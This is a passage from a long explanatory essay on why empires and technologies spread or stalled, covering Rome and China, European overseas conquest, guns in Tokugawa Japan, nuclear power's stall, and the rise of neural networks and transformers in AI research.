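This is good evidence that geography alone could have produced the contrast, but not that it did. The simulated states had no strategy and formed no alliances, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues only conjecture that adding these would strengthen the result. Real China was also less united than the simulated one. Between 221 BC and 1911 it was under one government for 1,142 of 2,132 years, a little over half the time. When the researchers added random crises, the simulated China repeatedly broke apart and reunited, as the real one had.

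The simulation did worse elsewhere. It produced too many large states in sub-Saharan Africa and placed the main empires of the Americas in Argentina and the eastern United States instead of Mexico and the Andes. The results improved after the researchers allowed for tropical disease, Africa's relative isolation and the slow spread of maize, but they chose these corrections after seeing the errors. The simulation also produced nothing like the Mongol Empire, probably because it tied a state's strength so closely to its farmland. This omission is serious for anyone studying the limits of empire, because the Mongols conquered more connected land than anyone else.

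### Why Rome had no successor

Rome is the other major exception to the simulation. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues gave the Mediterranean better harvests and Rome a military advantage, but neither change alone produced an empire the size of Rome's. Both together produced larger Mediterranean empires, though these did not regularly extend beyond the Alps. They also ran the simulation from the map of AD 250, when the Roman Empire already existed. If it collapsed, no later state restored it, whereas China always reunified after a collapse.

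The historian Walter Scheidel emphasises taxation in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He argues that the kings who took over the western Roman empire let its tax system decay and often rewarded soldiers with land instead of pay. Power passed to nobles, bishops and towns, which left later kings without the money or armies to conquer the continent. Europe then had several states of roughly similar strength. In China, by contrast, new dynasties rebuilt a central government that could count, tax and conscript its people.

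*Disruptive innovation in the economic organization of China and the West* (Root, 2022) argues that the Church and royal marriages also kept Europe divided. The Church blessed kings but preferred to deal with several, because one ruler over all of Europe would have limited its power. Root charts 622 marriage links among 239 royal houses, noble families and churchmen from the fourteenth century to the twentieth. If one royal line died out, the other families could form new alliances, so the system survived.

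But marriages could also bring territories together. After Rome, Europe came closest to having a single ruler under Charles V in the sixteenth century. He owed his lands mostly to his ancestors' marriages and lucky inheritances. He governed them as separate kingdoms and could not defeat the French, the Ottomans and the Protestant princes of Germany. In 1556 he gave up power and left his lands divided between his son and his brother.

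The tax explanation seems stronger than the marriage explanation because it can account for the weakness of kings soon after Rome fell, long before most of the marriages on Root's chart. It also fits well with the geographical explanation, since mountains made Europe harder to reconquer and kings with little tax revenue had less chance of overcoming them.

### The difficulty of keeping an empire

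Conquering land was often easier than keeping it. An army weakens as it moves away from home, because it has to transport supplies and leave soldiers behind to guard the route. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient. News also traveled slowly across a large empire, so a governor could defy the ruler for months before an army arrived.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a related problem into their simulation. The chance that a border hexagon breaks away is proportional to the number of hexagons on the state's border. A compact state that grows to four times its area has about twice as many border hexagons, and each is twice as likely to break away, so the state loses about four times as many in each period. It has to conquer that many new ones just to stay the same size. This is an assumption about how empires work, not evidence, but it helps to show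 how an empire could stop growing without meeting a stronger enemy.

Disputes over succession also weakened empires. Roman emperors had no firm right to choose the next emperor, who needed the support of the army and at least the symbolic consent of the Senate. The Mongols divided their empire after a war between two brothers who both claimed to be its supreme ruler. Root argues that such crises were rarer in China because its succession rules were clearer and emperors with large harems had many sons. China still had rebellions and long civil wars.

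Some rulers avoided the cost of direct rule. Chinese emperors often accepted tribute and ceremonial respect from Korea and Vietnam, and only occasionally tried to conquer them. Accepting tribute was much cheaper than garrisoning every province, but it left local kings in charge.

Better roads, ships and administration allowed later empires to grow larger, which probably explains much of why Britain ruled a larger share of the world's land than Rome did. But subjects and rivals can often copy what makes an empire strong. *Military Advantage in History* (Gallina, Gorman and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Defense Department, attributes Rome's long success partly to its ability to keep changing its army over about 600 years. The Mongols relied on mounted archers, whom their enemies could not easily copy, but the archers did little to settle who should rule the empire.

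Revolt became a greater problem as more people came to think of themselves as nations. Kaufman and colleagues point out that people with a strong local identity resist foreign rule more fiercely, and that other states' acceptance that every people should govern itself also helped end European colonial rule. Rebels in the second century could not appeal to a widely shared belief of this kind.

### How European rivalry led to conquest overseas

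Hoffman's explanation for Europe's conquests begins with gunpowder. The Chinese invented it, and armies across Asia used it skilfully, but by the eighteenth century Europeans had the best gunpowder weapons. Constant war is not enough to explain their lead. As Scheidel (2017) points out in a review also called *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, people in many other regions fought constantly too.

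In an earlier article, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), Hoffman treats war among rulers as a tournament in which they spend heavily to win a prize and learn by fighting. The basic idea works as follows. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost b to keep an army and a navy, then decides how much force to buy. If they buy z1 and z2 units of force, the first ruler wins with probability z1/(z1 + z2). A unit of force costs them c1 and c2, because some rulers can tax or borrow more easily than others. If each chooses the best reply to the other, together they buy

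z1 + z2 = P/(c1 + c2)

Suppose P is 100, b is 10 and both rulers pay 1 per unit. Each buys 25 units and wins half the time, for an average gain of 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so both have a reason to fight. But if the second ruler pays 3 per unit, he buys only about 6 units and wins a quarter of the time. His average return is then 25 − 18.75 − 10 = −3.75, so he is better off staying out. Without a serious opponent, the stronger ruler has little reason to spend money on better weapons.

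In Hoffman's theory, gunpowder weapons improve rapidly under four conditions, which the economist Dietz Vollrath summarises in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Rulers have to fight often, spend heavily, use gunpowder in particular, and be able to adopt new methods easily, including those of their enemies. Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. China was often too large to have an equal rival, and early guns were not very useful against the mounted nomads it fought in many of its wars.

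Better weapons let a small force hold a fort or control a sea route far from home. According to a review on H-France, Hoffman argues that this military skill also helped private expeditions conquer land overseas. Europe's division therefore helped Europeans build empires overseas, even though it prevented one within Europe.

Rivalry in Europe also meant that no single power kept the gains. Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, France and Britain attacked each other's colonies, and France helped the American colonists win independence from Britain. Much later, two world wars left the European powers poorer and less able to hold their colonies.

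### Disease, industry and local allies

Hoffman argues that neither disease nor industry is enough to explain European conquest, though both fit some places well. Smallpox and other diseases from Europe and Africa killed a very large part of the population of the Americas, which had never been exposed to them. Disease can't explain conquests in India, where people already lived with most of the same diseases. In tropical Africa, disease mostly protected the inhabitants, because malaria killed so many Europeans that few got far inland before quinine came into wide use in the nineteenth century.

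Industrialisation is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In another review, *Why did Europe conquer the World?*, Daudin (2016) writes that the conquest largely happened before the Industrial Revolution. But by Hoffman's own figures, Europeans' share of the world's land rose from 35% in 1800 to 84% in 1914, so they gained more than half of their 1914 share after industrialisation had begun in Britain. Steamships, railways and mass-produced rifles must have helped, especially in Africa. The tournament is a better explanation for the earlier conquests and for Europe's lead in weapons before 1800.

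Europeans also relied heavily on local allies. Hernán Cortés had only several hundred Spaniards when he first marched on the Aztec capital, and many thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs later helped him capture it. Most of the soldiers who conquered India for the British East India Company were Indian. Good weapons made the Europeans valuable allies, but the Europeans usually needed existing divisions to exploit. Colonial rule was fragile because it depended on the continued cooperation of local soldiers, officials and princes.

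### Languages, science and clothing after empire

An empire's culture can outlast its rule. Latin remained the language of scholars and the Catholic Church for more than a thousand years after the western Roman Empire fell, and its descendants include French, Spanish and Portuguese. About nine in ten native speakers of Spanish now live outside Spain. Spanish spread in the Americas through conquest, settlement and the deaths of many native people, but it remained the main language after the colonies became independent.

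Conquest does not always spread the conquerors' culture. The Mongols left few Mongolian speakers outside Mongolia and the neighbouring regions, and their rulers in Persia converted to Islam. Culture can also spread without conquest. Japan adopted Chinese characters although China never ruled it. Japanese officials began wearing Western suits in the 1870s, when no European power had colonised the country, because they wanted Western governments to treat Japan as an equal.

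Science has probably displaced more of its rivals than any language or style of clothing has. Universities almost everywhere teach the same physics and chemistry, although many people still use traditional medicine. Researchers in many countries contributed to modern science, so its spread was not simply the spread of European culture.

English has spread very widely but accounts for a much smaller share of language use, because many people learn it in addition to their own language. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported speaking it, more than 170 years after British officials began promoting it in schools.

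## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan and nuclear power

Gunpowder weapons helped Europeans build empires overseas. Japan copied European guns in the 1540s and was using them on a large scale by 1600, but did little to improve them over the next two centuries. Many experts expected nuclear power to displace its rivals, but its share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and is now about 9%.

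Firearms in Tokugawa Japan and nuclear power were both useful and available, but neither displaced its rivals. Japan kept its guns and stopped fighting wars, so the popular story that it gave up the gun is mostly wrong. Nuclear power stalled mainly because reactors became slow and expensive to build in most of the countries that had wanted them. Neither is a clear case of a society permanently refusing a technology it had strong reasons to use.

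### Guns in Japan's civil wars

According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese blacksmiths were making copies within two years. Japan was then divided among warring lords, who had good reason to buy effective weapons. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how one lord's army changed. In 1592 the Date family of Sendai gathered 100 gunners, 100 spearmen and 50 archers for the invasion of Korea. Eight years later it fielded 1,200 gunners in a force of about 2,670, with only 200 archers.

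Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of 1600 and founded a line of military rulers, the shoguns, who governed until 1867. More than 200 lords still ran their own territories, called domains. The shogun's forces crushed a large rebellion around Shimabara and Amakusa in 1637–38, and Japan then had no major war for more than two centuries.

### Perrin's claim and the guns in the villages

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan had gone back to the sword. As Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised the book, the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and returned to them only when an American fleet arrived in the 1850s. Perrin thought this proved that people can turn back a technology. He also thought it proved that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". Watt (1979), in *a giant step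 back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that.

Japanese historians have rejected the story itself since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects some of their evidence, much of it from domain records. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the rebellion of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area, and his successor returned them in 1639. By one estimate, Japan had 150,000 to 200,000 guns in this period.

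Villagers used most of their guns as farm tools, to kill or frighten off the boar and deer that ate their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the period people saw guns as farm implements and did not use them in conflicts with each other. Villages kept track of who held a licence. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because it judged him selfish, and gave it to someone it trusted more.

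Villagers had reason not to shoot each other, because in 1610 the shogunate threatened to destroy any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also seem to have informally agreed not to fire on each other. In most uprisings, villagers fired their guns only as signals, and lords feared losing their legitimacy among villagers if they shot protesters.

The warriors also kept their guns. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) traces firearms in the period's pageantry, and Galindo García describes how lords paraded them on journeys to the capital. Warriors made shooting a martial art with secret teachings, like swordsmanship. These practices are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that warriors despised guns as dishonourable.

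### What survives of the claim

Perrin was right that military development slowed. By 1643 the Japanese knew of the flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, but it never spread there. The shogunate also took control of gunmaking, because it did not trust many of the lords. From 1607 smiths at its main gunmaking centre had to report sales. It later paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they had less reason to sell in secret.

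But the timing doesn't fit a renunciation in 1637. Output at Sakai, another gunmaking centre, rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 2,500 in the 1660s, partly because the authorities had recognised hunting and crop protection as legitimate uses. It fell to 500 or fewer by about 1700. A matchlock can last for generations, so a fall in production doesn't show that people had stopped using guns.

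The arrangement began to break down before the Americans came. According to Howell, guns became weapons again from the 1840s, when villagers grew anxious about masterless warriors and other armed outsiders. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate needed modern weapons, but it could not defend the coast without letting the lords rearm too. Some lords bought Western rifles and helped to overthrow the shogunate in 1868.

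Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the American-led occupation after 1945, which set out to disarm a defeated enemy, rather than to the Tokugawa period. By March 1946 the authorities had collected 384,212 hunting rifles, which casts doubt on the claim that Japan had given up the gun three centuries earlier.

### The rise and stall of nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Twenty years later the commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had only 104 that year.

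Nuclear power's share of world electricity nearly halved after 1996, but its output did not collapse. According to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reactors generated 2,660 terawatt-hours in 2006 and 2,667 in 2024, a record by a very small margin. The share fell because total generation more than doubled and other sources supplied nearly all of the growth.

Many governments now want to build nuclear plants again. More than thirty have endorsed a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In May 2025 President Trump set a target of quadrupling American capacity by 2050, with ten large reactors under construction by 2030. In June the World Bank dropped its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power. In early 2026 Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which had stood idle for more than a decade. The owners of three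 closed American plants also plan to reopen them.

Even if all these plans succeed, nuclear power may not regain its old share of electricity. If capacity triples by 2050 while electricity use doubles, the share rises from 9% to 13.5%, still well below the 1996 peak. The record of past forecasts is a good reason to expect capacity to fall short of the target.

### Why construction stalled

American reactor orders had largely stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which is the most familiar explanation for the stall. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about thirty years. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind.

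Costs were also rising. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Delay itself is expensive because interest builds up while the plant earns nothing. If a builder borrows $10 billion at 8% for labour and materials, and spends it evenly over the construction period, the debt at the end is about $11.7 billion if construction takes 5 years and about $15.8 billion, or a third more, if it takes 12.

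Regulation explains part of the increase in costs. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required changes to plants that were already half built, so workers had to redo finished work. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 study in *Joule* that safety rules were one of several causes. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. Labour productivity at recent plants was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

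Accidents and public opposition mattered more in some other countries. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in 1978. Italy closed its plants after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Germany had already planned to phase out nuclear power, but it sped up the closures after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut its last three reactors in 2023. These decisions come closest to an outright refusal of nuclear power. Construction costs can't explain them, because the plants had already been built.

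Cheap rivals also hurt nuclear plants that were already running. Owners closed about a dozen American reactors between 2013 and 2022, often because shale gas had made electricity too cheap for the reactors to compete.

Four countries with large nuclear industries show how much the outcome depended on who was building and how.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2024 | Who built the reactors | Record |
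|---|---|---|---|
| France | about two thirds | One state utility, using a few standard designs | 58 reactors between 1977 and 1999, then one more, 12 years late |
| United States | just under a fifth | Dozens of utilities, using many designs | Steep rise in costs and many cancellations |
| South Korea | just under a third | One state-controlled utility, repeating its designs | Falling costs, but recent delays |
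| China | about a twentieth | A few state companies | Usually 5 to 7 years per reactor |

France began its programme in 1974, after the oil crisis exposed how much the country relied on imported fuel. Standard designs let it build quickly, although costs still rose. Grübler estimated in 2010 that the last French reactors cost far more per unit of capacity than the first, but later official figures showed a smaller increase. In 2016 Lovering and colleagues found that costs had fallen over time in South Korea. Their measure leaves out interest during construction, so it understates the cost of slow projects in particular. A scandal over forged safety certificates later delayed several Korean plants.

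China approved ten or more reactors every year from 2022 to 2025 and has nearly half of the reactors under construction worldwide. Nuclear power still supplies only about 5% of China's electricity because the country has added coal, solar and wind power even faster.

High construction cost is probably the best single explanation of the stall, but it resulted partly from the other causes. Protests and new rules caused delays that raised costs, and when orders stopped, builders lost the experience that might have made the next reactor cheaper. South Korea and China kept building, so they kept their trained crews and suppliers.

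### How one reactor design crowded out the rest

Light-water reactors were displacing most other kinds of reactor even as nuclear power struggled to compete with other energy sources. They use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction, and they make up nearly nine tenths of the world's nuclear capacity. The main alternatives use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or combine a gas coolant with graphite.

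The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light-water reactors beat rival designs largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. The Navy wanted a compact reactor in the early 1950s and invested heavily in the light-water design. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly to keep its lead over other countries, this design was the furthest along.

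In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and took large losses on them, expecting to recover the money on later orders. American subsidies and offers of enriched uranium helped the design spread to Europe. Each new plant gave engineers more experience with light water. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969, before the large expansion of its nuclear program. Light water was entrenched by the time the alternatives were ready to compete widely.

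Cowan cites engineers who thought other designs might have been better, but nobody can know how those would have performed with as much money and practice. Britain had trouble with its series of advanced gas-cooled reactors. The first one it started building, Dungeness B, took about 18 years to produce any power. Canada did much better with heavy-water reactors, which suited it because it had plenty of uranium and did not want to enrich it.

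Cowan's account of the timing is persuasive, whether or not light water was inferior. The case also shows that a design can win nearly all of a market while that market loses ground to alternatives. If another design would have been cheaper, lock-in may have contributed to nuclear power's stall. But French and Korean utilities built large fleets with light water, so lock-in was hardly the main obstacle.

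### Incumbents who pay for barriers

One theory of refusal blames the producers of the older technique. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, model an incumbent who pays legislators to regulate a newcomer. Suppose both techniques cost c per unit to produce, the newcomer is d times as productive, and regulation adds t to its cost. Buyers still choose the newcomer if

d × (c/(c + t))^α ≥ 1

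where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on the amount of the technique used. Let c and t both be 10 and α be 0.5. The newcomer then has to be at least 1.41 times as productive to overcome the regulation. If it is only 1.2 times as productive, the regulation keeps it out, and the incumbent may find the bribe worth paying. But if the newcomer's own production cost later falls below about 4.4, it wins even with the regulation in place.

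So lobbying should matter only when the older technique is a close rival and legislators are easy to influence. Comin and Hobijn tested this on 20 technologies in 23 rich countries. Democracy and effective courts sped up adoption more, and military rule slowed it more, when a technology had a close predecessor than when it did not. Comin and Hobijn estimated that lobbies account for 50% of the observed variation in adoption among technologies with a close predecessor.

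Comin and Hobijn did not measure lobbying directly. They assumed that lobbying caused any extra effect of institutions on technologies with close rivals, and the 50% figure depends on that assumption. Their example of China offers some evidence that lobbying can slow a new technology. By 1899 China had only 829 km of railway, while Spain had about 13 times as much. Boat owners and officials who profited from canal transport had obstructed the railways, though Chinese officials also feared foreign control of them. The model cannot explain permanent refusal, because Comin and Hobijn assume that barriers only delay a new technology.

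The theory fits Japan poorly. Swordmakers had no powerful lobby, and the warriors who might have defended the sword owned guns themselves. The shogunate restricted gunmaking to keep other lords weak. Comin and Hobijn mention a related idea, that elites may block a technology to protect their political power, but they do not test it.

Nuclear power fits the theory better in one respect. Its advantage over coal or gas was small, so any rule or delay that added to its cost could be decisive. But much of the pressure for those rules came from residents and environmental groups, not from coal companies. Democracy also seems to have had the opposite effect from the one the theory predicts, since voters stopped nuclear power in Austria and Italy while China's unelected government built reactors steadily.

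### Rivalry between states

Governments can also have reasons to overrule opponents of a new technique. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that governments do this more often when power is spread among many states, because falling behind is then more dangerous. They compared the adoption of 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries with how concentrated military, industrial and population resources were among states in each year from 1820 to 2008. When concentration was one standard deviation below average, use of a technology per person grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%.

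Past changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration, which is some evidence that the changes in concentration came first. The result was stronger without televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a war. The paper gives the example of Sweden, whose parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years but changed its mind soon after the Crimean War began in 1853. Supporters compared railways to fortifications.

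The data cover only one world over fewer than 200 years, and the distribution of power changed slowly, so other slow changes could have produced the same pattern. All 20 technologies spread widely, so the data are better evidence about how fast technologies spread than about refusals to adopt them.

This theory fits Japan very well if it covers rival lords as well as rival countries. The lords adopted guns quickly while fighting each other, stopped improving them once a single ruler had imposed peace, and bought new ones quickly after foreign warships appeared. Hoffman's tournament model, in which rulers improve their weapons only if they face a serious opponent, makes the same prediction.

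Nuclear power fits the claim only partly. France and South Korea both worried about relying on imported fuel, and South Korea also had a hostile neighbour. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the gas shortage that followed made several European governments keener on reactors. But reactor building was fastest in the 1970s and 1980s, during the Cold War, when power was very concentrated according to Milner and Solstad. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Nuclear power therefore gives the claim little support, though a single technology can't refute a claim about averages.

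### How common is lasting refusal?

AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies the future of AI, has collected examples of technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives. They include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The collection is useful because studies of how technologies spread usually leave such cases out.

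The researchers looked only for refusals, so their cases can't be used to calculate how often refusal happens. That would require a list of all the tempting technologies, which nobody has. Fifty refusals would be half of 100 such technologies but only 5% of 1,000.

The strength of the incentive is also hard to judge. A technology that looks tempting to an outsider may have been too expensive, as many reactors were, or of little use, as better guns were in peaceful Japan. Some refusals also apply to only some uses of a technology. In 2021, for example, researchers in Britain deliberately infected volunteers with Covid, although most vaccine developers relied on ordinary trials.

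Many refusals to use a technology are temporary. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. American regulators banned a group of streptococcal bacteria from vaccines in 1979 and lifted the ban in the mid-2000s. Several countries, including Belgium, decided to abandon nuclear power and have since changed that decision.

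It seems to be rare for every country to refuse a technology for several generations. Human reproductive cloning is one of the better candidates, because nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person in the thirty years since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Many countries ban it, but it would also be dangerous for the child, and few people seem to want it.

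## AI methods: from symbolic programs to transformers

Neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators, are now the standard method for working with language, images and speech, but for decades they were a minority interest in artificial intelligence (AI) research. According to Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, an earlier consensus had largely discarded them.

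How completely an AI method has displaced its rivals depends on how broadly the method is defined. Neural networks have displaced most of their rivals in those three areas, but not in ordinary statistics. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, quickly overtook its predecessor in language research, but developers now often combine it with other designs. Language models, which mostly write by predicting the next word, featured in only about a fifth of the papers at five major AI conferences in 2025.

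### From rules to neural networks

In the 1950s, researchers tried to make computers reason by writing logical rules for them. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as hundreds or thousands of such rules. People could inspect the rules easily, but somebody had to write each one and deal with the exceptions.

Statistical learning replaced many of the rules with estimates from examples. A spam filter, for instance, can count how often the word "prize" appears in spam and in ordinary mail, then combine the evidence from many words. By the 2000s, statistical learning was the usual approach to translation and speech recognition, though people still chose most of the features programs measured.

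A neural network learns the features too. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the unit passes on 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. During training, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times.

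Many of the main ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) notes that researchers lacked the hardware, software and data to use them on a large scale until the 2010s. The turning point came in 2012 at ImageNet, a contest in which programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The winner, later known as AlexNet, was a deep network, meaning one with many layers. It was wrong 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026). Within a few years, nearly all the leading entries used deep networks.

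### How a transformer works

Before 2017, neural networks for text were usually recurrent. They processed one word at a time and kept a running summary of fixed size, so details from early in a long text tended to fade.

A transformer keeps information about each earlier word separately. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. From each list it calculates three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values. This operation is called attention. The weight on token j is

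w_j = exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ exp(q·k_i/√d)

where q·k_j measures how well the query matches the key, d is the length of the lists, and the sum covers all the tokens that the query can see. Take the sentence "The ball burst because the dog bit it". Suppose that, for the token "it", the scaled match is 2 for "ball" and 0 for "dog", and ignore the other words. The weights are then e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, for "ball" and 0.12 for "dog", so the model's new representation of "it" draws mainly on "ball".

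A small neural network then processes each token separately, and the model repeats the two steps through dozens of layers. In a next-word language model, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program chooses one, adds it to the text and starts again.

Attention suits parallel hardware because the comparisons in a layer don't depend on each other. A recurrent network processes a text of 1,000 tokens in 1,000 successive steps, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens in a layer at once during training. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very quickly. When a transformer writes text, it usually produces one token at a time.

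The drawback is that long texts require a lot of computation and memory. Comparing each token with itself and all the earlier ones takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000. The model also has to store a key and a value for every token so far. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes these requirements as the main limits on scaling ordinary attention. Most of the transformer's present competitors are designed to reduce them.

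### How far each method has displaced its rivals

The transformer displaced recurrent networks in language research unusually fast, much faster than cars replaced horses. Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, classified the abstracts of language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022. The share using recurrent networks fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the share using transformers rose from zero to 47%. Transformers thus had 87% of the two designs' combined use about five years after their invention.

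A language model classified the papers, and it agreed with human judgments on 74% of a sample of about 100 abstracts, or 88% excluding papers outside the study's scope. The study's percentages are therefore approximate, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large change.

Transformers then spread to other kinds of data. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) examined 55,997 software projects and found that transformers were increasingly used in language work from 2018 and in computer vision from 2020. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that much the same machinery can process pieces of words, patches of an image or short segments of sound.

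Neural networks as a whole have displaced much less of ordinary statistics. Méndez Isla and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of scientific papers for 255 techniques and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. From 1990 to 2025, the most common technique was logistic regression, a much older statistical method, which appeared in 11% of these papers. "Neural network" appeared in 7% and "deep learning" in 4%. Logistic regression has lost share since 2016, but it still has a large niche in medicine. A doctor who wants to know how much smoking raises the risk of a disease can read an estimate directly from a regression, which is much harder with a neural network.

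Data in tables, such as a bank's loan records, are another niche, where methods that combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, still do very well. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree methods beat deep networks on 45 typical medium-sized data sets. That niche may be shrinking, because a transformer called TabPFN, trained on artificial tables, outperformed tree methods on small data sets in a 2025 study in *Nature*.

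*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) found that journal articles still emphasise topics such as fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conference papers are more likely to cover deep learning. Counts of conference papers therefore probably overstate how far the older methods have disappeared.

Language models are less dominant than public attention suggests, even at conferences. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted keywords in papers from five of the largest conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year mentioned language models. In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 did, or 19%. That year, 2,101 papers concerned diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, though some papers may belong to both groups.

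Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, grew from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, though its share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. It kept growing while a newer method attracted more attention, as coal did after oil arrived. Developers also use it to improve language models after their initial training, so the two partly complement each other.

### Is AI research becoming narrower?

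Klinger and colleagues worried that AI research might become locked in to deep learning before the method's weaknesses were clear. They took 1.84 million papers from a large online preprint archive, ending in August 2020, and used software to pick out those about AI. They grouped the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, removed 193 that were mostly too generic or hard to interpret, and used the rest to measure diversity in three ways.

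The first measure, balance, shows how evenly research is spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, the index that Cederman and colleagues used for European territory. The second, Weitzman diversity, adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores how many papers each one has. The third, Rao-Stirling diversity, combines the two ideas:

Σ p_i × p_j × d_ij

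Here p_i and p_j are the shares of two topics, and d_ij is the distance between them, which is small if the topics often appear in the same papers. If a field divides its work equally between two topics at a distance of 0.2, its score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With the same equal split at a distance of 0.8, the score is 0.4.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. The general pattern held under different definitions of AI and different methods of finding topics. In its first few years, deep learning therefore seems to have made AI research more varied, probably because researchers found so many new uses for it.

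Newer data suggest that researchers' attention has narrowed since then. Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and calculated how unequally the main keywords were used each year. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all use. It stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025.

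Lu and colleagues argue that a winning method uses up the variety of ideas that would have produced its successor. They count each noun in regular use as an idea. After AlexNet, and more sharply after the transformer, the number of active ideas rose towards a ceiling and then fell. They accept that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion.

The evidence for narrowing is stronger than the evidence for exhaustion. Nouns are only a rough measure of ideas, since authors may drop a word without abandoning what it described. The keyword data also cover all of computer science, in which AI's share of papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, so part of the increase in inequality may reflect AI's growth rather than less variety within AI. Lu and colleagues also report that 54% of researchers' changes of subfield were moves into AI, but up to 46% could have been moves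 out of it.

### Computation, hardware and companies

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known explanation for the success of neural networks in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly made quick progress by building human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that could use more computation later beat those programs. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. A method that keeps improving with more computation should therefore eventually overtake one that does not.

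Sutton's argument explains fairly well why learning beat hand-written rules, but it is less useful for explaining why transformers beat recurrent networks, which were also general learning methods. He chose his examples after the results were known, so we can't tell from them how many general methods failed.

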